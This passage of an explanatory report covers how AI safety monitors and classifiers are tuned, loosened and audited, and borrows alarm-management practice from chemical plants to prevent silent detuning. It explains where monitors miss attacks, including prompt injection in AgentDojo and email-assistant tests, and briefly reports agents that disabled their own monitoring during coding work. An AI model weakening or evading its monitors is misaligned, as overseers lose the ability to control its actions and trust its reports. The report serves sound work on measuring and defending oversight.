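| Meta, from January 2025 | Thresholds, shutdowns, extra review, rules, some better signals | US mistakes down by half, then by more than 75% | Prevalence, with changes in labelling |
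| Hidden safeguard, June 2026 | Made visible | A warning of more, no figure | Nothing |
| Cyber classifier, June 30 | Retrained to block more | A warning of more, no figure | One technique blocked over 99% of the time |
| Biology classifier, August 7 | Rules, boundary and training | All fallbacks down about 85% | "Generally" still triggers |
| Fable 5.1 cyber classifier, September | Rules and training | Fewer than Fable 5, in charts | Recall at the test's ceiling, in charts |

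Meta plainly weakened its monitoring by raising thresholds and shutting down classifiers, and its own account of violent content in the second quarter confirms that this had a downside. Anthropic's June 30 classifier was more sensitive, as it would have been with a lower threshold, although Anthropic achieved this by retraining the model. In August, Anthropic probably improved the detector and narrowed the margin at the same time. The September figures for cyber requests probably reflect both a real improvement and a change of policy.

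Anthropic's two announcements of the summer each give a figure for the improvement but describe the downside only in words. The post about making a classifier stricter has a number for what the classifier caught but none for the extra false alarms, while the post about making a classifier more permissive has a number for the alarms removed but none for misses. Readers would need both figures for each change to decide whether it was worthwhile.

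Outsiders can measure false alarms themselves quite cheaply. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, testers sent Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test through Claude Code:

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
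| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the questions were not the problem. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The testers stress that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but chance could explain that difference, since each subject had 15 questions. The blocks came as hard errors rather than fallbacks, and the testers warn that one such error can stop a larger automated job.

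The testers point out that a company can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model, so the name "Fable 5" doesn't identify which classifier is running. Anyone could send the same questions again after an update to see how many are still blocked, and repeating this test could reveal an unannounced change.

Outsiders can confirm that a classifier flags fewer requests, but they have to take the company's word that it still catches what it should. To measure what it misses, an outsider would have to ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks, which Anthropic's rules prohibit, and then find experts to judge whether the answers were dangerous. People the company invites, such as government institutes and paid testers, do that work instead. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the June 30 change and agreed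 that they were extraordinarily strong, but its post includes no figures from those tests.

### Filters that start switched off

A company can also weaken a check by changing its default setting. Google lets developers who build on its Gemini models filter harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, with a threshold for each. According to an earlier version of the documentation, *Safety setting*, the default for all categories was "Block some", which blocks content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. In the current version, *Safety settings*, the default is "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

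Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the severe harms covered by built-in protections that developers can't switch off.

Google justifies the new default by the models' "inherent safety", which presumably means that newer models produce less harmful content. If so, an extra filter would catch little and still raise false alarms. That argument is sensible, but the documentation doesn't compare what the old and new defaults let through. Google also doesn't mention false alarms as a reason, so the change isn't evidence that they led Google to loosen the default.

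Defaults matter because many people never change them, as with the alarm limits in San Francisco and probably the speed warnings in Mazdas. A developer who never chose any settings loses the adjustable filters when moving an app from an old Gemini model to a new one, and may assume that they still work as before.

Switching a filter off can also remove the evidence needed to reconsider the choice. In Google's interface for cloud customers, the "Off" setting neither blocks responses nor returns metadata about them, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. A developer using that setting can't later count how many responses the filter would have flagged.

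## How to measure the trade-off honestly

Anthropic's announcements in the summer of 2026 each gave a figure for only one kind of error. Anyone deciding whether to loosen a monitor needs figures for both kinds, and those figures have to hold for the traffic the monitor will handle next. Six rules help with this, each guarding against a mistake made in or exposed by recent evaluations. They apply equally to changes that make a monitor stricter.

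### Choose the unit and the false-alarm budget first

A false positive rate means little without its unit, such as actions, sessions or users. At its lower threshold, the example monitor flags 0.5% of harmless actions. If errors are independent, it interrupts 39% of sessions with 100 harmless actions, and 99% of users who run ten such sessions in a month. An operator could therefore make the same monitor look nearly perfect by counting actions, or unbearable by counting users. The best unit is the one that matches how false alarms harm people. That would be the action if each block takes a minute to clear, or the session if a single block ruins an overnight job.

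The team can then work out how many false alarms it can handle and report recall at the corresponding false positive rate. A team that monitors a million actions a day and can read 1,000 alarms can accept a false positive rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, the example monitor catches 46% of harmful actions.

Many evaluations instead report a ranking score, usually the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including thresholds no operator would use, such as those that flag half of all traffic.

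*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an audit from October 2026, shows how misleading that average can be. In one test, an agent built on a small open model worked through AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some tool results contain hidden instructions. Probes used the model's internal activations to predict whether the agent would follow those instructions. One probe had a ranking score of 0.92, but with its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless cases, it caught none of the 38 harmful ones. The earlier bell-curve example with averages of 0 and 2 has the same ranking score, yet it would catch 64% of harmful cases at the same false-alarm rate.

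Part of the gap arose because the ranking score treated each run of the agent as a case, while the budget applied to groups of ten attempts at the same task. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a group of ten has a 40% chance of at least one, so the threshold had to be much higher to keep the whole group within 5%. The audit describes the ten attempts as a stress test for systems that retry tasks. An operator whose agents run each task once would need to set the threshold on single runs and test it again.

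The ranking score can also favour the worse of two monitors. In another of the audit's tests, monitors had to predict when a model would refuse a request. Retraining one monitor to do well at low false positive rates lowered its ranking score from 0.934 to 0.918. Yet at the threshold for a 10% budget, its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result is only exploratory, because the test results were already known. A similar attempt for a 5% budget reduced recall.

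Even a correctly chosen rate can be wrong if nobody counts the alarms. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) rechecked 21 published versions of a classifier that looks for copied text. The original software had estimated error rates by interpolating between thresholds instead of applying the stated one. For one version, it reported a false positive rate of 50% when the true rate was 1.5%.

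### Count how many alarms are false

The share of alarms worth reading depends on the base rate as well as the false positive rate. To estimate that share, a team can draw a random sample of alarms and have people judge each one. The judges should separate false alarms from correct alarms that called for no action. For air traffic alerts, that choice of definition helped move the estimate from 47% to more than 80%.

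*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* examined four combinations of monitor and benchmark and found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the agent monitors' alarms were false. In total, 239 of the 510 alarms (47%) were false by the benchmarks' own labels. The false alarms didn't have clearly lower scores than the correct ones. If operators had raised the threshold in each combination just enough to remove the lowest-scoring fifth of alarms, they would have removed 50 false alarms and 54 correct ones, about the same result as deleting a fifth of the alarms at random.

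The paper therefore proposes a different way to sort alarms, in which the monitor's decisions stay the same but people review the likely false alarms first. In each of the four settings, the method starts with 40 sessions that people have verified as safe and that the monitor didn't flag, then trains a model to find similar sessions among the alarms. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled learning, because the model learns from known examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both.

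The difficulty is that the 40 known examples are safe sessions that the monitor accepted, while false alarms are safe sessions that it rejected, so the two may look quite different. The method deals with this in three steps:

- It shifts the safe examples towards the boundary between flagged and unflagged sessions, and avoids treating plausible false alarms as harmful during training.
- It trains several models and teaches a single model the order on which they agree.
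- It adjusts that order using similarities among the alarms and between alarms and safe examples.

Reviewers who read the first 27 alarms in the resulting order would find about 23 false ones, compared with 12 if they used the monitors' own scores and 18 if they used the best competing method, a language model that judged each flagged session afresh. This ordering could help engineers find the kinds of harmless work that trigger false alarms. Estimating the share of false alarms still requires a random sample, because 84% of the alarms at the front of the queue are false, compared with 47% overall.

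The 47% figure comes from benchmarks in which harmful sessions are common. On live traffic, a random sample of 100 alarms may not include any correct ones. The team could then conclude that at most about 4% of its alarms are correct, but it couldn't tell whether the true share is 1% or 0.1%.

### Recheck on new traffic

Operators often choose a threshold by adjusting it until few alarms go off on a set of harmless cases, called calibration cases, so the threshold will look good on those cases. Xiao tested how thresholds perform afterwards, using email assistants that passed their replies to one another. Some emails contained an instruction, not authorised by the user, to add seven to a ticket number. A reply counted as harmful if the next two assistants both carried out the instruction. The monitor flagged replies that closely resembled earlier emails.

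At its default threshold, the monitor raised far too many false alarms. Xiao therefore raised the threshold until none of the 192 calibration replies from either of two models triggered an alarm, and then tried new harmless replies:

| | Default threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration replies flagged, each model | not reported | 0 of 192 |
| New harmless replies flagged, GPT-6 Luna | 70 of 192 (36.46%) | 15 of 192 (7.81%) |
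| New harmless replies flagged, GPT-6.1 Sol | 98 of 192 (51.04%) | 69 of 192 (35.94%) |
| Harmful replies caught, GPT-6 Luna | 11 of 19 | 1 of 19 |

GPT-6.1 Sol produced no harmful replies, so the experiment can't measure the monitor's recall for that model. For GPT-6 Luna, both columns use the same 19 replies, so recall fell because of the higher threshold, not new traffic. The false alarms returned because the new requests were worded differently and their source emails had a different format. Xiao changed both at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

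The 192 calibration replies are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only 24 request templates, each combined with eight source emails. If each template counts as one observation, zero alarms in 24 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Chance in the choice of templates could therefore explain the 7.81% for GPT-6 Luna, but the 35.94% for GPT-6.1 Sol is too high for that explanation.

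At the default threshold, this monitor flagged all 123 replies that correctly quoted a message or reused a template at the user's request. Better calibration wouldn't have fixed this, because the monitor was detecting copying, which is often harmless. Half of the harmless tasks were designed to involve copying, so ordinary email would probably trigger fewer false alarms.

*ToolContractGate* (2026), which describes a check on agents' use of software tools, recommends two further tests before relying on such a check. The operator first replays recorded traffic with independently reviewed labels to measure false alarms and missed detections. The operator then runs the monitor beside the live system in a shadow deployment, where it records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Anthropic used a shadow deployment on a month of traffic from December 2025 to measure the 0.05% refusal rate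 of its newer classifiers.

A shadow deployment is fairly easy to run and doesn't annoy anyone, but it can't show how people and agents respond to a block. An agent that retries a blocked command in five ways could trigger five more alarms. The team should therefore count again once the change is live, and after every new model or major new use.

### What a guaranteed false-alarm limit means

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a way to set a threshold with a mathematical limit on false alarms. It works with any monitor that scores a session step by step. The operator collects n harmless sessions and notes the highest suspicion score in each, since one high score is enough to trigger an alarm. If k of those sessions would trigger an alarm at a given threshold, the operator chooses the lowest threshold for which

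(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the false-alarm budget. With 999 sessions and a budget of 1%, up to nine of them may trigger an alarm. If the next harmless session is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places lead to an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

That 1% is an average over all the sets of sessions the operator might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the budget with a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence, an exact calculation would allow only four of the 999 sessions to trigger an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses a similar rule and gives the smallest number of independent harmless cases, m, that can support any threshold at all:

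m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

The rule requires at least 59 harmless calibration cases for a false positive budget of 5%, 598 for 0.5% and 5,990 for 0.05%. One of the audit's tests had only 23, too few even for a budget of 10%, so the rule set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. A careless evaluator could have reported this as a false positive rate of zero.

The same method can limit misses instead, if the operator has harmful cases to calibrate on. With the 52 overreaching actions from Anthropic's test of Claude Code, a 10% limit on misses would require a threshold that missed no more than four of them. The operator would have to accept however many false alarms that threshold produced.

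All these limits assume that calibration and future sessions are exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell from the data which came first. The stricter version also assumes they are independent. If users start a new kind of work, the limits no longer hold. In the AgentDojo test, thresholds that the audit had certified for a 10% budget flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of harmless test cases. Chance alone would produce a result as high as 18.7% about once in 600 tries, so the test cases almost certainly differed from the calibration cases.

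Keeping false alarms within a limit also doesn't show how much the monitor catches. Schirmer and colleagues kept false alarms within the limit on two collections of harmful exchanges. A classifier trained for the kind of material in one collection caught nearly all the harmful exchanges there, but the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard never caught as many as 80% of those in the other.

### Break the results down by group

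A guaranteed limit applies to the average session, and an average can hide a group for whom the monitor is nearly unusable. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this for Anthropic's first generation of classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The version in this test looked for information about chemical weapons, and it blocked far more harmless material when the chemistry was advanced:

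| Material | Share that the classifiers blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations with Claude | 0.38% |
| 1,000 user conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Ordinary chemistry exam questions | 1.50% |
| Expert chemistry exam questions | 26.05% |

The figures for conversations leave out requests that Claude would have refused anyway. If experts sent 1% of all questions and had 26% of them blocked, while everyone else had 0.1% blocked, the average block rate would be 0.36%. A company could truthfully publish that average even though about a quarter of its expert users' questions were blocked.

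The expert questions come from an exam designed to be very hard, so working chemists might have fewer than 26% of their questions blocked. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the harmless exam questions while resisting attacks equally well. This suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry to classify the questions correctly, which a better detector could fix.

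*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's next generation of classifiers, which evaluates each answer together with its question instead of checking the two separately, as the older system did. Its probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic on to a stronger classifier. The new design itself may account for only a small part of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, because Anthropic had also rebuilt the older design, and the rebuilt version's refusal rate was only 0.073%.

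The paper gives no separate figure for expert chemistry. It mentions that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so chemists may have gained less than the average user.

Groups can also differ in how they use a product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that look for requests to carry out cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and set the thresholds on short prompts too. They then added prompts that contained whole code repositories, with the harmless ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens:

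| Probe | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

On short prompts, the three probes look similar. On long ones, the averaging probe misses nearly every attack because it averages a few harmful lines with hundreds of thousands of harmless ones, but it also has the lowest false positive rate of the three. A team that broke down only the false alarms by prompt length would have chosen the worst probe, so teams need both error rates for each range of prompt lengths.

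The probe in the last row, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.71% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Security professionals would get about ten times as many false alarms as other users, and they are also the most likely to know how to work around a monitor or switch it off.

Breaking results down also leaves fewer cases in each group. In the AgentDojo test, a text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2 of 14 harmless cases that involved the messaging service Slack, and in none of the other 61. The 14% rate for Slack is a warning sign, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 40%. A team that wants to certify that the false-alarm rate in each group is no higher than 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases from each group.

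### Measure misses directly

False alarms appear in the monitor's own records, but someone has to look for misses among the actions it didn't flag. With the example monitor at its lower threshold, a person checking those actions at random would need about 300,000 reviews to find one miss, which would take 5,000 hours at one minute each.

Reviewing actions that score just below the threshold is much more efficient. In the example, about 17,800 unflagged actions a day score between 2 and 2.58, and about 1.8 of them are harmful. A reviewer would find a miss about once in 10,000 reviews, and this band contains just over half of all misses. But harmful actions that show no signs of harm that the monitor can detect score much lower, so this review would never find them.

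Planted test cases let a team measure recall even when real harmful cases are rare. The team puts known harmful examples into the monitor's input stream, in a way that causes no harm, and counts how many the monitor catches. If recall has been 80%, about 36 planted cases are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. One workable rule is to investigate whenever the monitor misses 12 or more of the 36. This would happen about 4% of the time if recall were still 80%, and 84% of the time if it had fallen to 60%.

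Detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 60% takes 36 cases, while detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 530. Both calculations treat the old recall of 80% as exactly known. If the team has to measure recall before and after the change on different sets of cases, it needs about 82 cases in each set to detect the fall to 60%.

For a simple threshold change, the team can do better by running the same planted cases at both settings. Raising the threshold can only reduce catches, so any case the monitor flagged before but doesn't flag now was lost because of the change. The team then needs the cases only to estimate the size of the loss.

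Airport security has long used planted cases, in a system called Threat Image Projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of luggage, software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and the software then reveals that it was a test. Supervisors can measure how often each screener misses threats, and the screener gets feedback that real work almost never provides.

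Planting threats also makes targets more common. In the luggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed far fewer targets when targets were common. Frequent planted cases should therefore keep human reviewers more alert, as long as the reviewers can't tell planted threats from real ones. Boredom doesn't affect a purely software monitor, so planted cases only measure its performance.

The main objection to planted cases is that they may not resemble real ones. A projected gun might have an unnaturally sharp outline, and screeners may come to recognise images they have seen before. Tests of AI monitors can have the same problem. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that keeps records of agents' work and removes passwords and other credentials from them. It removed all 14 planted credentials, but its developers had designed them to match the software's rules. The paper acknowledges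 that the test shows the software removes what it was built to recognise, but does not measure how many real credentials it would miss.

Planted cases that are too easy to detect can also hide most of the effect of a threshold change. Suppose real harmful actions in the example have an average score of 3 and planted ones an average of 5. When the operator raises the threshold from 2.58 to 3.29, recall falls from 99% to 96% on the planted cases but from 66% to 39% on the real ones.

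Starting from real events can make planted cases more realistic. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) tests a monitor that checks whether pilots and controllers follow procedures. Dangerous situations are rare in recorded traffic, and nobody can create them on purpose with real aircraft, so the researchers changed one detail in recorded events, for instance by removing a required reply or making an action half a second too late. A team with an AI monitor could likewise change one command in a recorded session so that it goes beyond what the user allowed.

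Companies still need to check results from synthetic cases against real misses. Claude Code's classifier missed 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic attempts to send out data, but 17% of the real cases of an agent overreaching. These are different kinds of harm, so the gap doesn't prove that the synthetic cases were too easy. But a company that tested only the synthetic cases might have expected far fewer misses than it would get.

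### Give intervals, not single figures

The 17% comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, and another 52 cases could easily have given a different result. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of independent cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 9 misses in 52 cases, the interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. A miss rate of 9% might be acceptable for a task where 30% would not be. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take about 220 cases.

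Intervals are especially useful when a count is zero. The AgentDojo probe that caught none of 38 harmful cases could have a true recall of up to about 9%. *NovaFabric*'s 14 catches out of 14 are consistent with a true recall as low as 78%, even if the planted credentials were perfectly realistic.

The formula is reliable only if the cases it counts are independent. *ToolContractGate* reports results on 900 records, which repeat 45 constructed cases under different settings, and notes that the records are not independent samples. Only ten of its examples are safe. A monitor that flagged none of the ten could still have a false positive rate as high as 28%.

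An interval also accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. Anthropic's 52 cases leave out any overreach that nobody noticed, and a larger sample collected in the same way would leave it out too. The interval also doesn't account for changes in how people label cases, such as the one that made Meta's figures for violent content hard to compare. A team can deal with labeling changes by having the same people judge a mixture of old and new cases without knowing which are which.

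### A one-page report for a threshold change

Anyone approving a threshold change also needs to know how much worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be for the change to be a mistake. Few developers publish anything like this, but Kramár and colleagues state that they weight the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate when choosing a threshold.

The weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors, so a heavier weight on false alarms does not mean that one false alarm counts as worse than one miss. If 10 prompts in a million were harmful, the weights would make one missed attack as bad as about 10,000 false alarms. A report should therefore state how many false alarms it treats as equal to one miss, along with the base rate it assumes.

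Here is a sample report for the example monitor, with invented test results. The team proposes to raise the threshold from 2.58 to 3.29 because users complain about interruptions. The unit is one agent action. The team replayed 100,000 harmless actions from the past two weeks, none of which it had used to choose the threshold, and ran the same 400 planted cases at both settings. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

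| | Current threshold, 2.58 | Proposed threshold, 3.29 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.50% (0.46–0.55%) | 0.05% (0.04–0.07%) |
| False alarms a day, in a million actions | 5,000 | 500 |
| Sessions of 100 harmless actions with a false alarm, if errors are independent | 39% | 5% |
| Correct alarms in a random sample of 200 | 0 (0–2%) | 2 (0.3–4%) |
| False positive rate for security staff, 1,000 actions | 4.0% (3–5%) | 0.6% (0.3–1.3%) |
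| Planted cases caught, of 400 | 265, or 66% (61–71%) | 155, or 39% (34–44%) |
| Planted database deletions caught, of 100 | 70% (60–78%) | 40% (31–50%) |
| Misses a day if 10 actions in a million are harmful | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Misses a day if 100 in a million are harmful | 34 | 61 |
| Implied price of a miss, if 10 in a million are harmful | 4,000 false alarms | 460 false alarms |
| Next check on new traffic | – | Two weeks after the change |

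The change would avoid about 1,600 false alarms for each extra miss. Uncertainty about recall alone gives a range of 1,400 to 1,900. The estimate depends far more on the base rate, which is a guess. If 100 actions in a million are harmful, the change would avoid only about 160 false alarms for each extra miss.

If each false alarm takes one minute to handle, the manager has to decide whether saving about 27 hours of programmers' time justifies missing one more harmful action. If harmful actions are ten times as common, the time saved per missed action falls to less than three hours. The manager could reasonably approve the higher threshold for an agent that tidies up code and refuse it for one that can delete customer databases.

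## How to prevent silent detuning

A one-page report helps only if someone writes it before the change and later checks that the approved setting is still in force. Chemical plants and refineries have rules for both, because their control systems may have thousands of alarms that staff can silence or adjust.

### How process plants manage alarms

Three documents describe the usual practice. An association of industrial equipment users issued the guide EEMUA 191 in 1999, and PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) covers its fourth edition. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, written for British safety inspectors, treats IEC 62682 as good practice.

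These documents require every alarm to call for some action by the operator. In a review called rationalisation, engineers and operators record each alarm's likely cause, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it. An alarm that calls for no action should be removed or changed to an ordinary message. David Strobhar, who co-edited the ISA-18.2 clause on these reviews, writes in Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing* that 40% to 50% of the alarms on an unreviewed unit need no action or duplicate another alarm.

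The standards also set targets for how many alarms one operator should get. An average of one every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time. These targets largely reflect the practical experience of the companies on the committees, according to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*.

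The flood limit has some independent support. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) cite an analysis of simulator training videos in which operators needed about 49 seconds per alarm. If alarms should take up no more than 80% of an operator's time, the limit is about one alarm a minute.

An operator can shelve a distracting alarm, which hides it for a preset time. Siemens' *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* (2014) explains that the alarm then returns automatically, so nobody can forget it. Until then, the operator can view it in a list of shelved alarms.

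A lasting change needs approval first. Once colleagues have reviewed a new alarm limit, staff enter it in a master database, and the control system records who made the change, when, and the old and new values. Staff also compare the live settings with the master database from time to time, with a target of zero unauthorised changes. In an example from Siemens, a limit has moved from 10.0 to 99.99, which could effectively disable the alarm while leaving it on the list of active alarms.

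### Stricter rules for safety systems

Another standard, IEC 61511, covers automatic systems that shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. Staff sometimes have to bypass part of such a system, for instance to test a sensor. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the relevant clauses. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know how long the bypass may last, and locks or passwords must protect the bypass switches. A note to the standard suggests enforcing the time limits and capping the number of bypasses active at once.

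Companies apply these rules through permits. Mosaic's *EHSS North America Business Critical EHS Device Bypass Permit* lasts at most seven days, after which staff need a new one. Chevron prohibits bypassing critical protections to maintain production in abnormal conditions.

US law is stricter still for offshore platforms. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General platform operations*, staff may take a safety device out of service only temporarily and only for startup, maintenance or testing, so frequent false alarms aren't a valid reason. Staff must visibly mark the bypassed device and monitor its function until it is working again. They also need the regulator's approval before bypassing fire or gas detection during startup.

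These rules require something else to make up for the protection lost in a bypass. Uber did the opposite in Tempe when it held back emergency braking after removing the second operator from the car.

### Evidence from before and after

The clearest example of people restoring an alarm they had weakened comes from a Solvay chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas. exida's *Solvay plant Reduces Downtime and Improves Safety through Alarm Management* reports that operators had three to four pages of standing alarms and began to ignore them. Staff had left the alarm horn off since the plant was commissioned because of the nuisance alarms. Equipment sometimes shut down without anyone noticing, which interrupted production.

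Solvay reviewed about 9,000 alarms over six months. Operators received 84% fewer alarms, only 10 to 12 were active at a time, and staff turned the horn back on. Some of the reduction came from better detection. For example, the system no longer raised a low-pressure alarm when someone had switched a pump off.

But exida sold Solvay its advice and software, and the plant introduced training and new displays at the same time. The account also includes no count of dangerous conditions that no longer trigger an alarm. The meetings took at most about 200 hours, or an average of 80 seconds per alarm, so the team can't have examined every alarm in depth. Many alarms on similar equipment probably needed little discussion.

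Other plants report large reductions. In exida's *Specialty chemical producer executes successful DIY alarm rationalization*, the number of enabled alarms fell from 17,188 to 4,773. Ng and Ueda, in *Alarm Rationalization for Improving Safety*, report a 66% cut in nuisance alarms. Both accounts come from companies that sell alarm reviews and are unlikely to write about the ones that failed.

Reising and Montgomery studied 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the target of less than one alarm every ten minutes, and about another quarter were at the manageable level. Only two came close to the flood limit, perhaps because neither had a serious upset during the study. Twenty-four consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Typical consoles probably did worse than this sample, since companies found it easier to supply data from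 their better ones.

So the targets are achievable, but publishing a standard doesn't make plants meet them. Strobhar complains that alarm systems are still bad after more than 25 years of guidance. He blames the fear that makes operators and engineers resist deleting even useless alarms. One told him "I feel better having it". He adds that none of the alarm-related events he has examined happened because an alarm was missing. But suppressed warnings contributed to the crash on Guam, which is a reason not to generalise from his experience.

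A target for the number of alarms can encourage detuning, because the easiest way to meet it is to raise the alarm thresholds. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* notes that most standards and guidelines measure the load on operators, and only a small fraction consider what operators do in response. A company that copies such a target for its AI monitor should therefore also set a minimum recall.

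No study here compares plants that enforce change control with plants that don't, so this evidence doesn't isolate its effect. The case for change control rests on how weakening happens, as with the undocumented, open-ended agreement on Guam.

### The same controls for an AI monitor

Most of the plant practices have a direct equivalent for AI:

| In a process plant | For an AI monitor |
|---|---|
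| A written reason for each alarm | For each rule, the harm it guards against, who responds and how quickly |
| A limit on alarms per operator | A limit on prompts per user and alerts per reviewer |
| Shelving that ends by itself | An expiry date on every exception |
| Approval, with a record of old and new values | Numbered versions of thresholds and exception lists, with one owner who approves changes |
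| Comparison with the master database | A daily automatic comparison of live and approved settings |
| Other protection during a bypass | Logging and review of whatever the exception lets through |

The limit on alarms in industrial plants needs adjusting for AI monitors, because diagnosing a fault in a refinery takes longer than reading a short command. But the developer who complained of clicking something every ten seconds was getting 60 requests in ten minutes, six times the level at which a plant declares an alarm flood.

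Hazard analyses for industrial plants typically assume that an operator responds correctly to an alarm nine times out of ten, provided the action is simple and the signal clear, according to an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. A company that counts human approval as a layer of protection should therefore measure how well that approval works.

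Each alarm, block and approval should include the version number of the settings in effect at the time, so that an investigator can see which threshold and exceptions applied. The version number has to identify the classifier as well as the model it protects.

The owner of these settings should not be responsible for how fast the product or its users work, because that responsibility would give them a reason to set the threshold too high. However, an owner who is responsible only for misses could make the monitor so sensitive that users bypass it. A more senior manager should therefore set the false-alarm budget and the minimum recall, and leave the owner to find settings that meet them.

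A daily comparison protects against changes that skip this process. On programmers' computers, it would find the forgotten rule that lets every Python command run. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had found agents weakening its monitoring during routine coding work. The check therefore has to be independent of the person or agent doing the work.

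The company also needs an alert for when the monitor stops reporting, since a broken monitor can be mistaken for a quiet day. At a threshold of 2.58, the example monitor raises about 35 alarms every ten minutes. If traffic is steady, ten minutes of silence almost certainly means a fault. At a threshold of 3.29, it raises about 3.5 alarms every ten minutes, and ten silent minutes would occur by chance four or five times a day, so the alert should go off only after an hour of silence. For a monitor that seldom raises alarms, the team can plant an obvious test case every hour and check that it triggers an alarm.

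Finally, a change should revert automatically if recall on planted cases falls below an agreed minimum. Suppose the minimum for the example monitor is 60%, and its true recall is 66%. With only 36 planted cases, measured recall would fall below 60% by chance in about one test in five, so harmless changes would keep being reverted. With 400, that would happen in fewer than one test in a hundred.

The team should set a fixed minimum for recall rather than limit how much recall each change may lose. If each change could cut recall by up to three percentage points, ten changes could cut it by 30. The team should also test all active exceptions together, because several narrow ones can add up to a large gap in the monitor's coverage.

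### One change from complaint to expiry

In this invented case, a security team complains that the example monitor raises 200 false alarms a day on its work. The team's agents take 5,000 actions a day, and the monitor flags 4% of the harmless ones because checking the company's own machines for weaknesses looks much like attacking them. The team lead asks to raise the threshold from 2.58 to 3.29 for the whole team.

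| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1, morning | The monitor's owner reads 50 of the team's alarms. All are false, and 40 come from one scanning tool running on the company's test machines. |
| 1, afternoon | At the requested threshold, the monitor catches 155 of 400 planted cases, or 39%. The minimum is 60%, so the owner refuses the request and drafts an exception for the scanning tool, valid only for this team and 12 listed test machines. With the exception active, the monitor catches 261 of 400, compared with 265 before. The owner approves it for 14 days. |
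| 2 | The team's false alarms fall to about 40 a day. A reviewer starts reading 20 of the exempted actions a day. |
| 6 | The daily comparison finds that someone has extended the exception to every machine in the company. The software restores the approved version and notifies the owner. |
| 13 | The team and the owner get a reminder that the exception will soon expire. |
| 15 | The exception ends. Engineers have meanwhile given the classifier the list of test machines, and the retested monitor raises 45 false alarms a day on the team's work and catches 266 of the 400 planted cases. The team doesn't ask for another exception. |

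The higher threshold would have removed slightly more false alarms than the narrow exception, leaving 30 a day instead of 40. But it would have made the monitor miss 110 more planted cases, while the exception made it miss only four more. The owner found the better option by reading 50 alarms, which takes less than an hour at one minute each.

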